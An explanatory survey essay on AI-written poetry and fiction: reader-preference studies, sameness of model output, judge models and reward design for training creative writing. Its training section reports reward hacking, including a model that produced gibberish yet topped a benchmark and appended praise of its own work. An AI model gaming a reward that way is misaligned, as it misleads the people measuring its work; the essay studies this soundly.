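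In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known experiment on AI poetry. Each of 1,634 people read five lesser-known poems by one of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, mixed with five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in the same poet's style. Porter and Machery used the first five poems the model produced for each poet, without selecting for quality.

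In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, readers correctly identified whether a poem was written by AI or a human 46.6% of the time. Random guessing would almost never score that far below 50% over more than 16,000 guesses. The readers seem to have shared a mistaken idea of what AI poetry looks like.

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated some of the poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. According to Nature Asia's press release, people who knew nothing about the authors rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. People who believed an AI had written a poem rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people who believed a person had written it, regardless of who actually had. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI-generated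 nonsense.

About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. The more experienced readers did not do measurably better, but few of them were experts.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to the paper's claim that the two kinds of poem are "indistinguishable". He found that a crude rule correctly identifies about 88% of the AI poems and about 88% of the human ones. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. Readers would probably have done well too if they had first seen a few examples of each kind.

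### Trained writers against models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared expert readers with general ones. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers and models worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content.

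Readers then saw one human passage and one AI passage without labels. They chose the better-written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers were the expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 people with college degrees were the general readers.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, except for the excerpts they had based the test on. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

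| AI passage | Question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with instructions only | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Model with instructions only | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

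The paper mostly gives odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For example, it reports an odds ratio of 8.16 for the experts' choices on style after fine-tuning. If p is the chance of choosing the AI passage, this ratio is

(p / (1 − p))²,

because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts preferred the AI passage by about three to one, not eight to one. The percentages for models with instructions only come from the same conversion.

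When the models were given only instructions, experts strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers slightly preferred the AI ones. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, although the experts' preference on quality was modest. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, caught 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

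*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports stronger figures for an experiment of the same design. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. Three experts judged each pair in the 2025 paper, so counting majority verdicts instead of individual votes could produce a difference this large. When the expert writers learned that they had preferred AI writing, some lost confidence in their own taste.

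However, the AI passages were compared with a younger writer's imitation of Han Kang, not with Han Kang's own work, and many good writers would do better in their own voice. A passage of 450 words also doesn't show whether a model can sustain a plot or develop a character over a whole novel.

### Experiments from 2026

In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz in which readers chose between human and AI versions of five passages. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude had picked the human passages and written its own version of each. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. FlowingData (2026) notes that short, isolated passages don't need sustained coherence, and predicts that human writers will do better on longer ones for now.

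The quiz also showed how far tastes can differ. Its feedback cited a line from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, "As well ask men what they think of stone", as an example of clunky human writing, but at least one reader thought it was the strongest sentence in the quiz.

Researchers at Villanova University gave 1,682 readers three whole stories by people and three that an AI had generated from them, the Beijing News reports. Readers struggled to tell which were which and often rated the AI versions higher, according to Mehrotra's *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (2026). CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) reports that they still valued work more when they believed a person had written it. With so many readers, the average ratings of these six stories should be precise, but three pairs are too few to show how AI stories compare with human ones in general. The AI also started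 from stories that people had invented.

Two smaller studies tested poetry on readers with more relevant training. For *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 in Hebrew poetry. They introduced a principle, asked for poems, criticised them and asked for revisions, but never managed to teach the model consistent rhyme and metre. Fifty humanities students and graduates then each judged three of its poems and three by established poets. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. The researchers had chosen 20 of the model's 30 test poems, partly to avoid near-duplicates, so this result reflects their selection and coaching as well as the model's ability.

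In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers studying Korean literature each ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. Each set contained a human poem, an ordinary poem by GPT-5.2 and one it wrote with guidance about form. With two points for first place and one for second, the human poems averaged 48.8 points per evaluator, the guided poems 45.0 and the ordinary ones 26.2. The guidance therefore closed most of the gap without further training, though the rankings didn't measure the poems' quality.

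These experiments used older models than the best ones available in December 2026, which may well write better. Software can still often identify the author when readers can't. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. Practice seems to help readers recognize AI text. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of the quirks of AI fiction, cites a paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect it accurately.

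#### Does the label change the verdict?

Porter and Machery found that people rated poems lower if they believed an AI had written them. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) looked for the same effect in fiction. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words each. Each participant read one story and saw a human author's name, an AI's name or no name.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI name and 4.37 with no name. With 254 participants, differences this small could easily be chance, but the results are also compatible with a real penalty of half a point for the AI label. The label had a much clearer effect on how much work people imagined had gone into the story. They estimated that it took about 148 minutes to write if they thought the author was human and 6 minutes if they thought it was Claude. People who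 imagined more work also tended to enjoy the story more.

The average may also combine opposite reactions. Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, while those who liked AI showed little or no reluctance.

### What readers and researchers find wrong

*Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing assistant developed with professional writers, lists complaints from earlier studies. Writers found AI fiction repetitive, clichéd and short on subtext, with predictable, moralising endings. Clichés seem to matter especially to experts. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the more machine-like the detector rated a passage, the less MFA-trained readers liked it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this link. General readers minded much less.

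#### Characters

*CASPER in the Machine*, from the University of North Carolina and two other universities, suggests a more specific problem with AI characters than the flatness critics often complain about. It compared the protagonists of 200 human-written stories from Reddit with those of 4,400 stories by eight models. For each protagonist, a language model chose one description from each of eight pairs of opposites, such as complex or simple, and open or guarded about their feelings.

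Most protagonists in both the AI and human stories were complex, coherent and easy to understand. The AI protagonists were more likely to change during the story, but they were also more likely to be stylised types. The AI stories more often ended with everything resolved, while most of the human stories left something about the protagonist open.

Larger models did not write noticeably different characters from smaller ones. But all eight models were fairly small or old, so the finding may not apply to current ones. The largest was either a 70-billion-parameter model or GPT-4o-mini. The human stories came from amateurs, who may write differently from published novelists.

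#### Time is a river

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two models also wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

The researchers measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Unrelated texts score about 0.1 to 0.2, and identical texts score 1. Across 100 open-ended requests, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

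Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the problem, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that between 20 and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of all pairs scored that high, so a shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity.

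Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the models' metaphors about time mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study shows how often human writers would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write answers for comparison, but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Thennal D K and Hatzel compared stories by models and people and found that the models' stories were more alike, so human habits probably don't explain all of the sameness.

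Better instructions help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers too unusual to classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

### Scoring a piece of writing

In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, before the models were fine-tuned, MFA-trained readers agreed on which passage was better written with a kappa of 0.41, compared with only 0.08 for general readers. This means two experts agreed on roughly three-quarters of pairs and two general readers on about 55%, where chance alone would give a little over half. General readers still showed a statistically clear overall preference for the AI passages, because a slight shared leaning is detectable across thousands of votes, but that preference is a very poor guide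 to which passage a particular reader will like.

The experts' agreement on quality rose to 0.67 for the fine-tuned passages, so they were not choosing at random between texts too similar to tell apart. They agreed that the AI passage was better in quite a few of the pairs.

#### Automatic measures of creativity

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers have looked for measures that a computer can calculate. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested four:

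- **Creativity Index:** how much of the wording does not already appear on the web.
- **Perplexity:** how improbable the wording is according to a language model.
- **Templates:** how many texts contain a common sentence pattern, such as article, adjective, noun, verb.
- **Judge model:** the average score from a language model that follows written criteria.

The researchers applied these measures to plots and to solutions for practical problems. In each table cell, the first number is for the texts they counted as creative and the second is for the others.

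| Measure | Human and AI plots | Unconventional and conventional solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (higher is more creative) | 0.72 and 0.53 | 0.76 and 0.75 |
| Perplexity (higher is more creative) | 7.03 and 7.36 | 13.98 and 14.11 |
| Texts with a common template (lower is more creative) | 77.3% and 96.7% | 38.7% and 31.9% |
| Judge model, out of 5 | 2.69 and 2.02 | 3.02 and 2.60 |

Perplexity gives the wrong order in both columns, though only slightly, and templates give the wrong order in the second. The judge model gives the right order in both, but it could not separate accepted research papers from rejected ones, and its verdicts were only 40% consistent when it assessed the same text three times.

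The first column is also flawed because Lu and colleagues counted every human plot as creative and every AI plot as uncreative. A program that only detects AI writing would therefore look like an excellent measure of creativity, even though it would give a low score to a brilliant plot by a machine.

Models that are good at one aspect of creativity aren't necessarily good at others either. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on eight tasks and measured quality, novelty and diversity separately. Models that scored well on novelty often did no better, or did worse, on quality and diversity. A single creativity score therefore depends on how much weight its designers give to each part.

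#### Benchmarks with judge models

Benchmarks for longer writing usually rely on judge models too. For *SAGE* (2026), GPT-5-mini and a Claude model scored about 30 stories, and their scores had a correlation of 0.775. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two models would put a random pair of stories in the same order about 78% of the time.

Language models can agree with each other about a poem and still disagree with people. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models* (2025), two scholars of classical Chinese poetry scored 150 AI poems. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.3 with the models' scores, both for relevance to the theme and for authenticity of language. At that level, the scholars and the models would rank two poems in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models were all poor at judging whether a poem followed the strict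 rules of classical verse, so adding more models of the same kind would not fix the problem.

Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 human opinions on each item, found that judge models also matched people's ratings less well when the people disagreed with one another. A single score cannot show that half of a story's readers love it and the other half hate it.

Judge models may favour writing like their own. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the training after text prediction makes a model's own stories more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable stories when it acts as a judge. Before trusting any judge, the researchers checked that it could tell a complete story from the same words in random order, from the first sentence alone and from a story on a different topic. These checks are a sensible minimum, but a judge could pass them without being able to tell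 a good story from a bad one.

Some benchmarks test specific features of a story instead of its overall quality. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) uses seven, including tests of whether the opening situation is clear and whether the narrator's viewpoint stays under control. The paper's own model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. Its developers also designed the benchmarks, so the comparison may favour their idea of good fiction. A clear opening helps many stories, but a writer may want to confuse the reader at first, and a high score for clarity doesn't show whether a confusing opening would have been better.

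### What would a discovery be in poetry?

When a model settles an open problem in mathematics, its answer is both correct and new. It is fairly easy to check whether a poem's wording is new, since a program can search for earlier uses of each phrase, but it is much harder to say what would make a poem correct. New wording is also easy to produce. A program that picks words at random will soon write a line that nobody has written before, which is why Hou and colleagues measure quality alongside novelty.

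One answer is that a poem succeeds if readers prefer it without knowing who wrote it. Marginal Revolution's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024) takes roughly this view of Porter and Machery's experiment, and argues that complaints about the readers' poor taste do not much weaken the result. Blind preference is a good test of some things, such as likely sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues use it to argue that AI books could take sales from human authors, and ordinary book-buyers' taste matters more to sales than experts' taste does.

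Reader preference has two problems as a test of discovery. Readers disagree, as the experts and general readers did before fine-tuning, and their preferences do not distinguish an original poem from a copy. In the 2024 experiment, one of ChatGPT's imitations of Dickinson began with the first stanza of her own "Hope is the thing with feathers", and one of its Chaucer imitations was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. A reader who did not recognise the stanza might reasonably prefer it to another poem, even though ChatGPT had copied it.

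Experts liked the fine-tuned passages, which were not copies. But the task was to imitate a living author's style, working from an outline of a passage that the author had written. The strongest evidence that models can please expert readers therefore comes from a task that left little room for originality.

The opposing view is that originality depends on what people have already written and what a particular reader knows. Comparing time to a river, for example, was presumably striking once. On this view, the sameness of AI writing is a serious fault even if readers like each text. Tohar and colleagues also discuss theories in which a community decides what counts as art. They suggest that originality in AI poetry lies partly in how people guide the model and select from its output.

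This view explains the copied stanza better, but it makes it easy to confuse a poem's merits with its author's reputation. If people rate the same poem lower when they think a machine wrote it, part of their rating reflects the supposed author rather than the poem. Ignorance also doesn't explain every preference for AI text, since MFA-trained readers chose the passages from fine-tuned models 58% of the time.

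None of these experiments asked well-read people to search a large body of AI writing for something new without knowing its source. That would be a fairer test of discovery, though even good readers may miss what is new. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen unsigned poems. Davis quotes George Orwell's account, in which students praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, and one called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins "the worst poem I have ever read". Hopkins died in 1889 and most of his poems were not published until 1918, but later poets learned a great deal from his rhythms.

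## Can a training signal for good writing be built?

Training a model to write better stories takes a score for every draft, and readers are too slow to provide one. The oldest substitute collects their opinions in advance. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give the answers they preferred higher scores. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model,

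P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the two scores. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new drafts without asking anyone.

Reward models that work well elsewhere do badly on creative work. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two leading reward models on Chinese texts, and they picked the preferred answer about 91% of the time on a general test but only about 56% of the time on creative writing, where guessing would give 50%. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) adds that a reward model trained on non-experts' rankings can recognise only the quality that those people can.

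A judge model needs no preference data, because developers can ask a general language model which of two stories is better. The order of the stories can affect the answer, so researchers often ask twice with the order swapped. In Jia and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. Judge models also tend to favor machine prose, which is a more serious problem. Li, Jin and colleagues removed sections from good academic papers and had two models write replacements. Judge models preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. Training a model to score well with such a judge would push it away from expert writing.

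Developers can also give the judge a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that grade several qualities from those that break a task into yes-or-no questions. Even a yes-or-no question can depend on the judge's taste if it asks whether the emotions are forced rather than whether a lighthouse appears. In the test with academic papers, a standard rubric made the results worse, and the model's version then won every time.

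Two further methods are meant to simplify the judge's task or improve its standards. One rewards a draft for beating other drafts of the same story, so the judge compares drafts instead of giving each one a score. The other derives the judging criteria from published expert writing.

### What a weak judge costs

Suppose a judge's scores and the true quality of the drafts both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r. A program generates N drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. On average its score lies E standard deviations above the mean, but its quality lies only r × E above the mean. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives

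E ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4,

which is 3.24 for 1,000 drafts. If r is 0.3, the chosen draft is about one standard deviation better than average, or better than 84% of drafts. A perfect judge would find one better than 99.9% of them.

Generating more drafts does little to make up for a weak judge. When r is 0.3, increasing the number of drafts to a million raises the gain only from about 1 to 1.5 standard deviations. A perfect judge choosing from just ten drafts achieves a slightly larger gain.

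Real judges are in this range. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 500 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. If p is the share of pairs on which a judge agrees with the screenwriters, the bell-curve assumption gives r = sin(π(p − 0.5)).

| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters | Implied r | Gain from best of 1,000, in standard deviations |
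|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that gives only a score | 54.1% | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| Judge trained on screenwriters' choices | 68.3% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 1 | 3.2 |

These correlations are rough. They treat the screenwriters' verdicts as the truth, but expert readers often disagree, so the judges look worse than they are. On the other hand, the researchers chose pairs that differed in qualities such as pacing and dialogue, which probably made the pairs easier to judge than two random drafts.

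### Why harder optimisation makes the judge worse

The calculation also assumes that r stays the same however strongly the search optimises for the reward. If longer stories in the original sample tend to be better because they have room for a proper plot, the scores of a reward model that favours length will match readers' judgements fairly often. But a model trained to maximise those scores can pad every story, and then length no longer predicts quality.

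Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Asking people to rate the output at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers let a "gold" reward model stand in for them. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's choices, optimised a language model against the second one, and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. For picking the best of many drafts, the gold score followed

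d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's original ones (strictly, it is the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, for example, the gold score rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10, while the score being optimised keeps rising.

The αd part is roughly what the bell-curve calculation predicts, since E also grows almost in proportion to d. The βd² part is the loss from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which that calculation leaves out because it holds r fixed. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger language models started out better but overoptimised by about the same amount. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern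 in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Jia and colleagues saw a severe case of this when they trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter base model on writing tasks against a conventional reward model. Its answers began to turn into gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, higher than any other model they tested. It had also learned to append praise of its own work, which took up about 22% of its output.

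The researchers trained another copy against a judge that compares two texts, writes a critique and then scores both. This model, Writing-Zero, did much better on their own test set, and self-explanation took up less than 5% of its output. But its judge had beforehand been less accurate than the conventional reward model, agreeing with people on 57.5% of creative pairs against 64.7%. Accuracy on ordinary drafts is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will hold up during training. The two copies also used different training algorithms, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

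### Rubric Curriculum RL

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a judge useful for longer by changing its criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and used a frozen copy of it as the judge. The training used no human ratings or stronger models.

This can work only if the model recognises good stories better than it writes them. To measure this generation-verification gap, the researchers had the model write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and choose the story that won most often. An outside judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen story to unselected ones more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model. However, it was measured only by GPT-5.2's judgments.

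The paper also works out what the gap consists of. With two drafts, it equals

the average of D × (q − ½),

where D is the difference in quality between the drafts and q is the chance that the judge picks the better one. If drafts differ by 10 points on average and the judge is right 70% of the time whatever the difference, choosing between two drafts gains 2 points over taking one at random. Under idealised assumptions, a small training step improves the average story in proportion to this gap. The gain disappears if the drafts become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If training finds flaws that the judge likes, q falls below ½ and further training makes the stories worse.

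#### Pairwise rewards and a changing rubric

For each prompt, the model writes eight drafts, and the judge compares them on one criterion at a time. A draft's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. The average reward across the eight drafts is always ½, so the model can't raise it by making every draft score equally well with the judge. It can still learn the judge's biases, because a draft that fits them beats the others.

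Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asked. Every 100 steps the researchers add another, such as plot coherence or character depth, until there are 13. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the older ones share the rest. At step 250, for instance, character depth counts for half, and plot coherence and following the prompt count for a quarter each. A draft that beats six of its seven rivals on character, three on plot and two on following the prompt gets

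½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 2/7 ≈ 0.61.

Judging criteria separately makes each comparison more informative. An overall verdict that weighs 13 criteria equally provides only about 1/169 as much information about any one of them as a direct comparison on that criterion would.

The researchers set the curriculum to move on after 100 steps, based on a test that trained models on one criterion alone. The models kept getting better at that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined. This is a small-scale version of the curve that Gao and colleagues found.

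With a fixed rubric and absolute marks, the trained model's win rate against the original model on the FictionBench benchmark soon levelled off at about 55 to 65%, even though its marks kept rising almost to the maximum. Its stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray symbols mid-sentence. With the changing rubric, the win rate was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300.

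The name of the method gives the curriculum most of the credit, but the results suggest that pairwise comparison did more:

| Reward | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing Bench win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute marks | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Changing rubric, absolute marks | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Changing rubric, pairwise comparison | 73.9% | 69.3% |

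The curriculum added 4.3 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other, but only when combined with pairwise comparison. The researchers also tried three random orders of the criteria, which scored from 51.4% to 72.1% on Creative Writing Bench, so a difference of 1.1 points means very little.

When Motwani and colleagues applied the method to health advice, by contrast, most of the improvement came from the curriculum, and pairwise comparison added little. They suggest that criteria such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects are easier to check, so absolute marks are already fairly reliable.

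#### What the human win rate shows

Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the trained model and one by the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.548, which is good for fiction. This is the best evidence that the training improved the stories, because it doesn't rely on a language model to judge them.

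But the original model was a weak baseline. On FictionBench, it beat the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 without this training only 12.1% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter version 1.8% of the time. Training raised these figures to 40.0% and 27.9%. That is a large improvement, but a model twice the size would still have produced better stories without the training. Motwani and colleagues found that larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, gained more over their own starting points. It is unknown whether the method would help the best current models.

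A win also doesn't mean the model found a new way to write. In one example from the paper, the trained model's story has more inventive detail about a colony's peoples but is recognisably the same story as the untrained model's. The untrained version begins "The envoy's boots clicked against the cobblestones", and the trained version begins "The envoy's boots crunched over the gravel". Both call the colony or its streets a mosaic, and in both an official tells the envoy that something is a luxury ("understanding" in one, "listening" in the other).

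### Learning from screenwriters and published authors

The judge in *Rewarding Creativity* depends much more on people. Professional screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of stories but recorded only which story was better. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write out reasons, and kept about 1,400 cases in which it agreed with the screenwriter whichever story it was shown first. They trained the judge on these reasons, then rewarded it for matching the screenwriters' remaining labels and the verdicts on further pairs where several strong models agreed.

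A 72-billion-parameter writing model trained against this judge beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of human comparisons, lost 25.4% and tied the rest. So a judge that disagrees with screenwriters on almost a third of pairs can still provide a useful training signal, provided its errors aren't all biased in the same direction. The model had also trained on about 30 billion fragments of story-related text beforehand, so the comparison with Gemini doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the judge.

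Li, Jin and colleagues needed no new ratings. They cut off out-of-copyright fiction in the middle of a scene and had a model continue it. They treated the author's continuation as the better answer. Another model then repeatedly rewrote the instructions for generating rubrics, to make the resulting rubrics score the author's continuation above the machine's. They told this second model to look for real differences in quality instead of superficial signs of machine writing.

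In a trial on academic papers, the experts' sections scored 4.2 points lower than the model's under the early rubrics and 2.76 points higher under the final ones, on papers that weren't used to develop the rubrics. The early rubrics were long checklists of content, which rewarded the model for cramming a summary of the whole paper into every section, while the later ones rewarded leaving things out.

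Rubrics built this way may merely detect machine writing. A check on the papers suggests they do more, since the gap between human and machine scores was 1.39 points for highly rated human papers but 0.37 for poorly rated ones. A model can still overoptimise for the rubrics. After one round of training, the model's score on the first set of paper rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, where 10 is the human level, but its score on a second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A round of training that included the second set brought that score back to 10.4.

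For stories, training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on the learned rubrics from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 6.8. That comparison favours the trained model because it was trained on these criteria. In a blind test it beat its untrained version 19 to 1, but the judges were the researchers.

| Project | What the reward learned from | Human comparisons with the starting model |
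|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | About 10,000 comparisons of writing | 47 wins, 106 ties, 13 losses |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | Screenwriters' comparisons and agreement among models | 72.4% wins, 10.1% ties, 17.5% losses |
| Li, Jin and colleagues | Published fiction | 19 wins, 1 loss |
| Motwani and colleagues | Nothing beyond 13 written criteria | 70.5% wins |

All four methods improved on their starting models, but the models, prompts and raters were too different for the table to show which method is best. Jia and colleagues' entry is for a second model that had already been trained on writing. That model beat a version trained with a conventional reward model by only 28 to 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be chance.

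*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a model on both highly rated human stories from Reddit and a judge's comparisons. Using human writing as the standard helps keep the model from learning some of the judge's odd preferences. It also partly restores the limit on imitation, because the model is rewarded for whatever distinguishes existing authors' writing from its own. A rubric can score a machine's text above the expert's, as the paper rubrics did, but the method includes no search for kinds of stories that no expert has written.

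#### Checks that a program can do

Part of the difference between human and machine prose is easy to measure. Li, Jin and colleagues noticed that judge models missed features such as sentence length, so they wrote a program to compare these features in the generated text and the author's own, and multiplied the reward by its score.

| Feature | Human | Before training | Judge's reward only | Judge and program |
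|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score (human = 10) | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training against the judge alone had doubled the average sentence length, well past the human figure. The program corrected most of that increase without lowering the rubric score. The judge's scores evidently didn't depend on whether sentences averaged 27 words or 20, though many readers would care about the difference. These checks take little compute and are consistent, but they catch only the oddities that someone thought to measure.

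### Why training narrows the range

A reward can make a model repetitive even if it accurately reflects readers' preferences. Suppose a model uses two openings equally often at first, and 60% of readers prefer the first opening while 40% prefer the second. If a draft's reward is its average win rate against the model's own drafts, the reward for the first opening is always 0.1 higher, however common that opening becomes. In the idealised training that Motwani and colleagues analyse, each update multiplies a draft's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward and β sets the size of the step. With β at 1, each update multiplies the odds in favour of the first opening by e^0.1. After 50 updates, the model uses that opening 99.3% of the time.

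Asking more readers would only measure the 60% more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that such effects persist as preference data grows. It cites evidence that training on human feedback made summaries less varied, both for the same request and across different ones. Imitation, which means training only on examples, doesn't have this bias built in. Depending on the model and the data, it can produce writing that is more varied than the examples.

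*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) is the largest survey of the result in poetry. Sixteen models wrote over 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published poems. Some of that difference may come from the collection's small size of 1,442 poems.

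The models could produce far more rhymes than they normally did. Even the least varied one rhymed 3,794 different words. Researchers have a similar dispute about whether reinforcement learning removes abilities or makes rare ones rarer. In this survey, at least, the rare rhymes were still available. But the survey included no base models, so it can't show how much of the repetition came from later training.

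Researchers have tried to restore variety in several ways, often at some cost:

- **Staying near the starting model:** A penalty for moving too far from it limits the narrowing but also limits learning. When Motwani and colleagues added one, their FictionBench win rate fell from 73.9% to 50.5%.
- **Rewarding unusual drafts:** A bonus for drafts whose internal representation in the model differed from the others' reduced the win rate to 60.0%, though it helped slightly on another benchmark.
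- **Changing the criteria:** The curriculum kept 93% of the model's original entropy, a measure of how uncertain its next fragment of text is, while the fixed rubric kept 73%. High entropy can mean varied wording without varied ideas.
- **Adjusting the finished model:** *CreativityNeuro* (2026) alters a model's weights directly. When asked for unrelated words, the original models drew 25.5% of their answers from their ten favourites, and the adjustment cut this by 10.2 percentage points. In paragraph-length answers it reduced repetition by only 5.5%.

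Other attempts include choosing less probable words, training on more unusual text and asking for several answers at once. Matthews and Hamilton write that these remedies often fail to generalise. Pairwise rewards compare only drafts written for the same prompt, so they don't penalise a model for repeating itself across prompts.

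## Does skill gained on checkable problems carry over to writing?

The lack of a good reward for fiction would matter less if practice on mathematics and code also made models better writers. One hypothesis is that it does, because a model that learns to plan a proof, notice its mistakes and start again could do the same with a novel. Another is that training mainly improves whatever the model practised, since a reward for correct answers doesn't measure how a sentence sounds. Karpathy expects creative work to lag behind mathematics and code, which assumes something like the second hypothesis.

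### Training on mathematics alone

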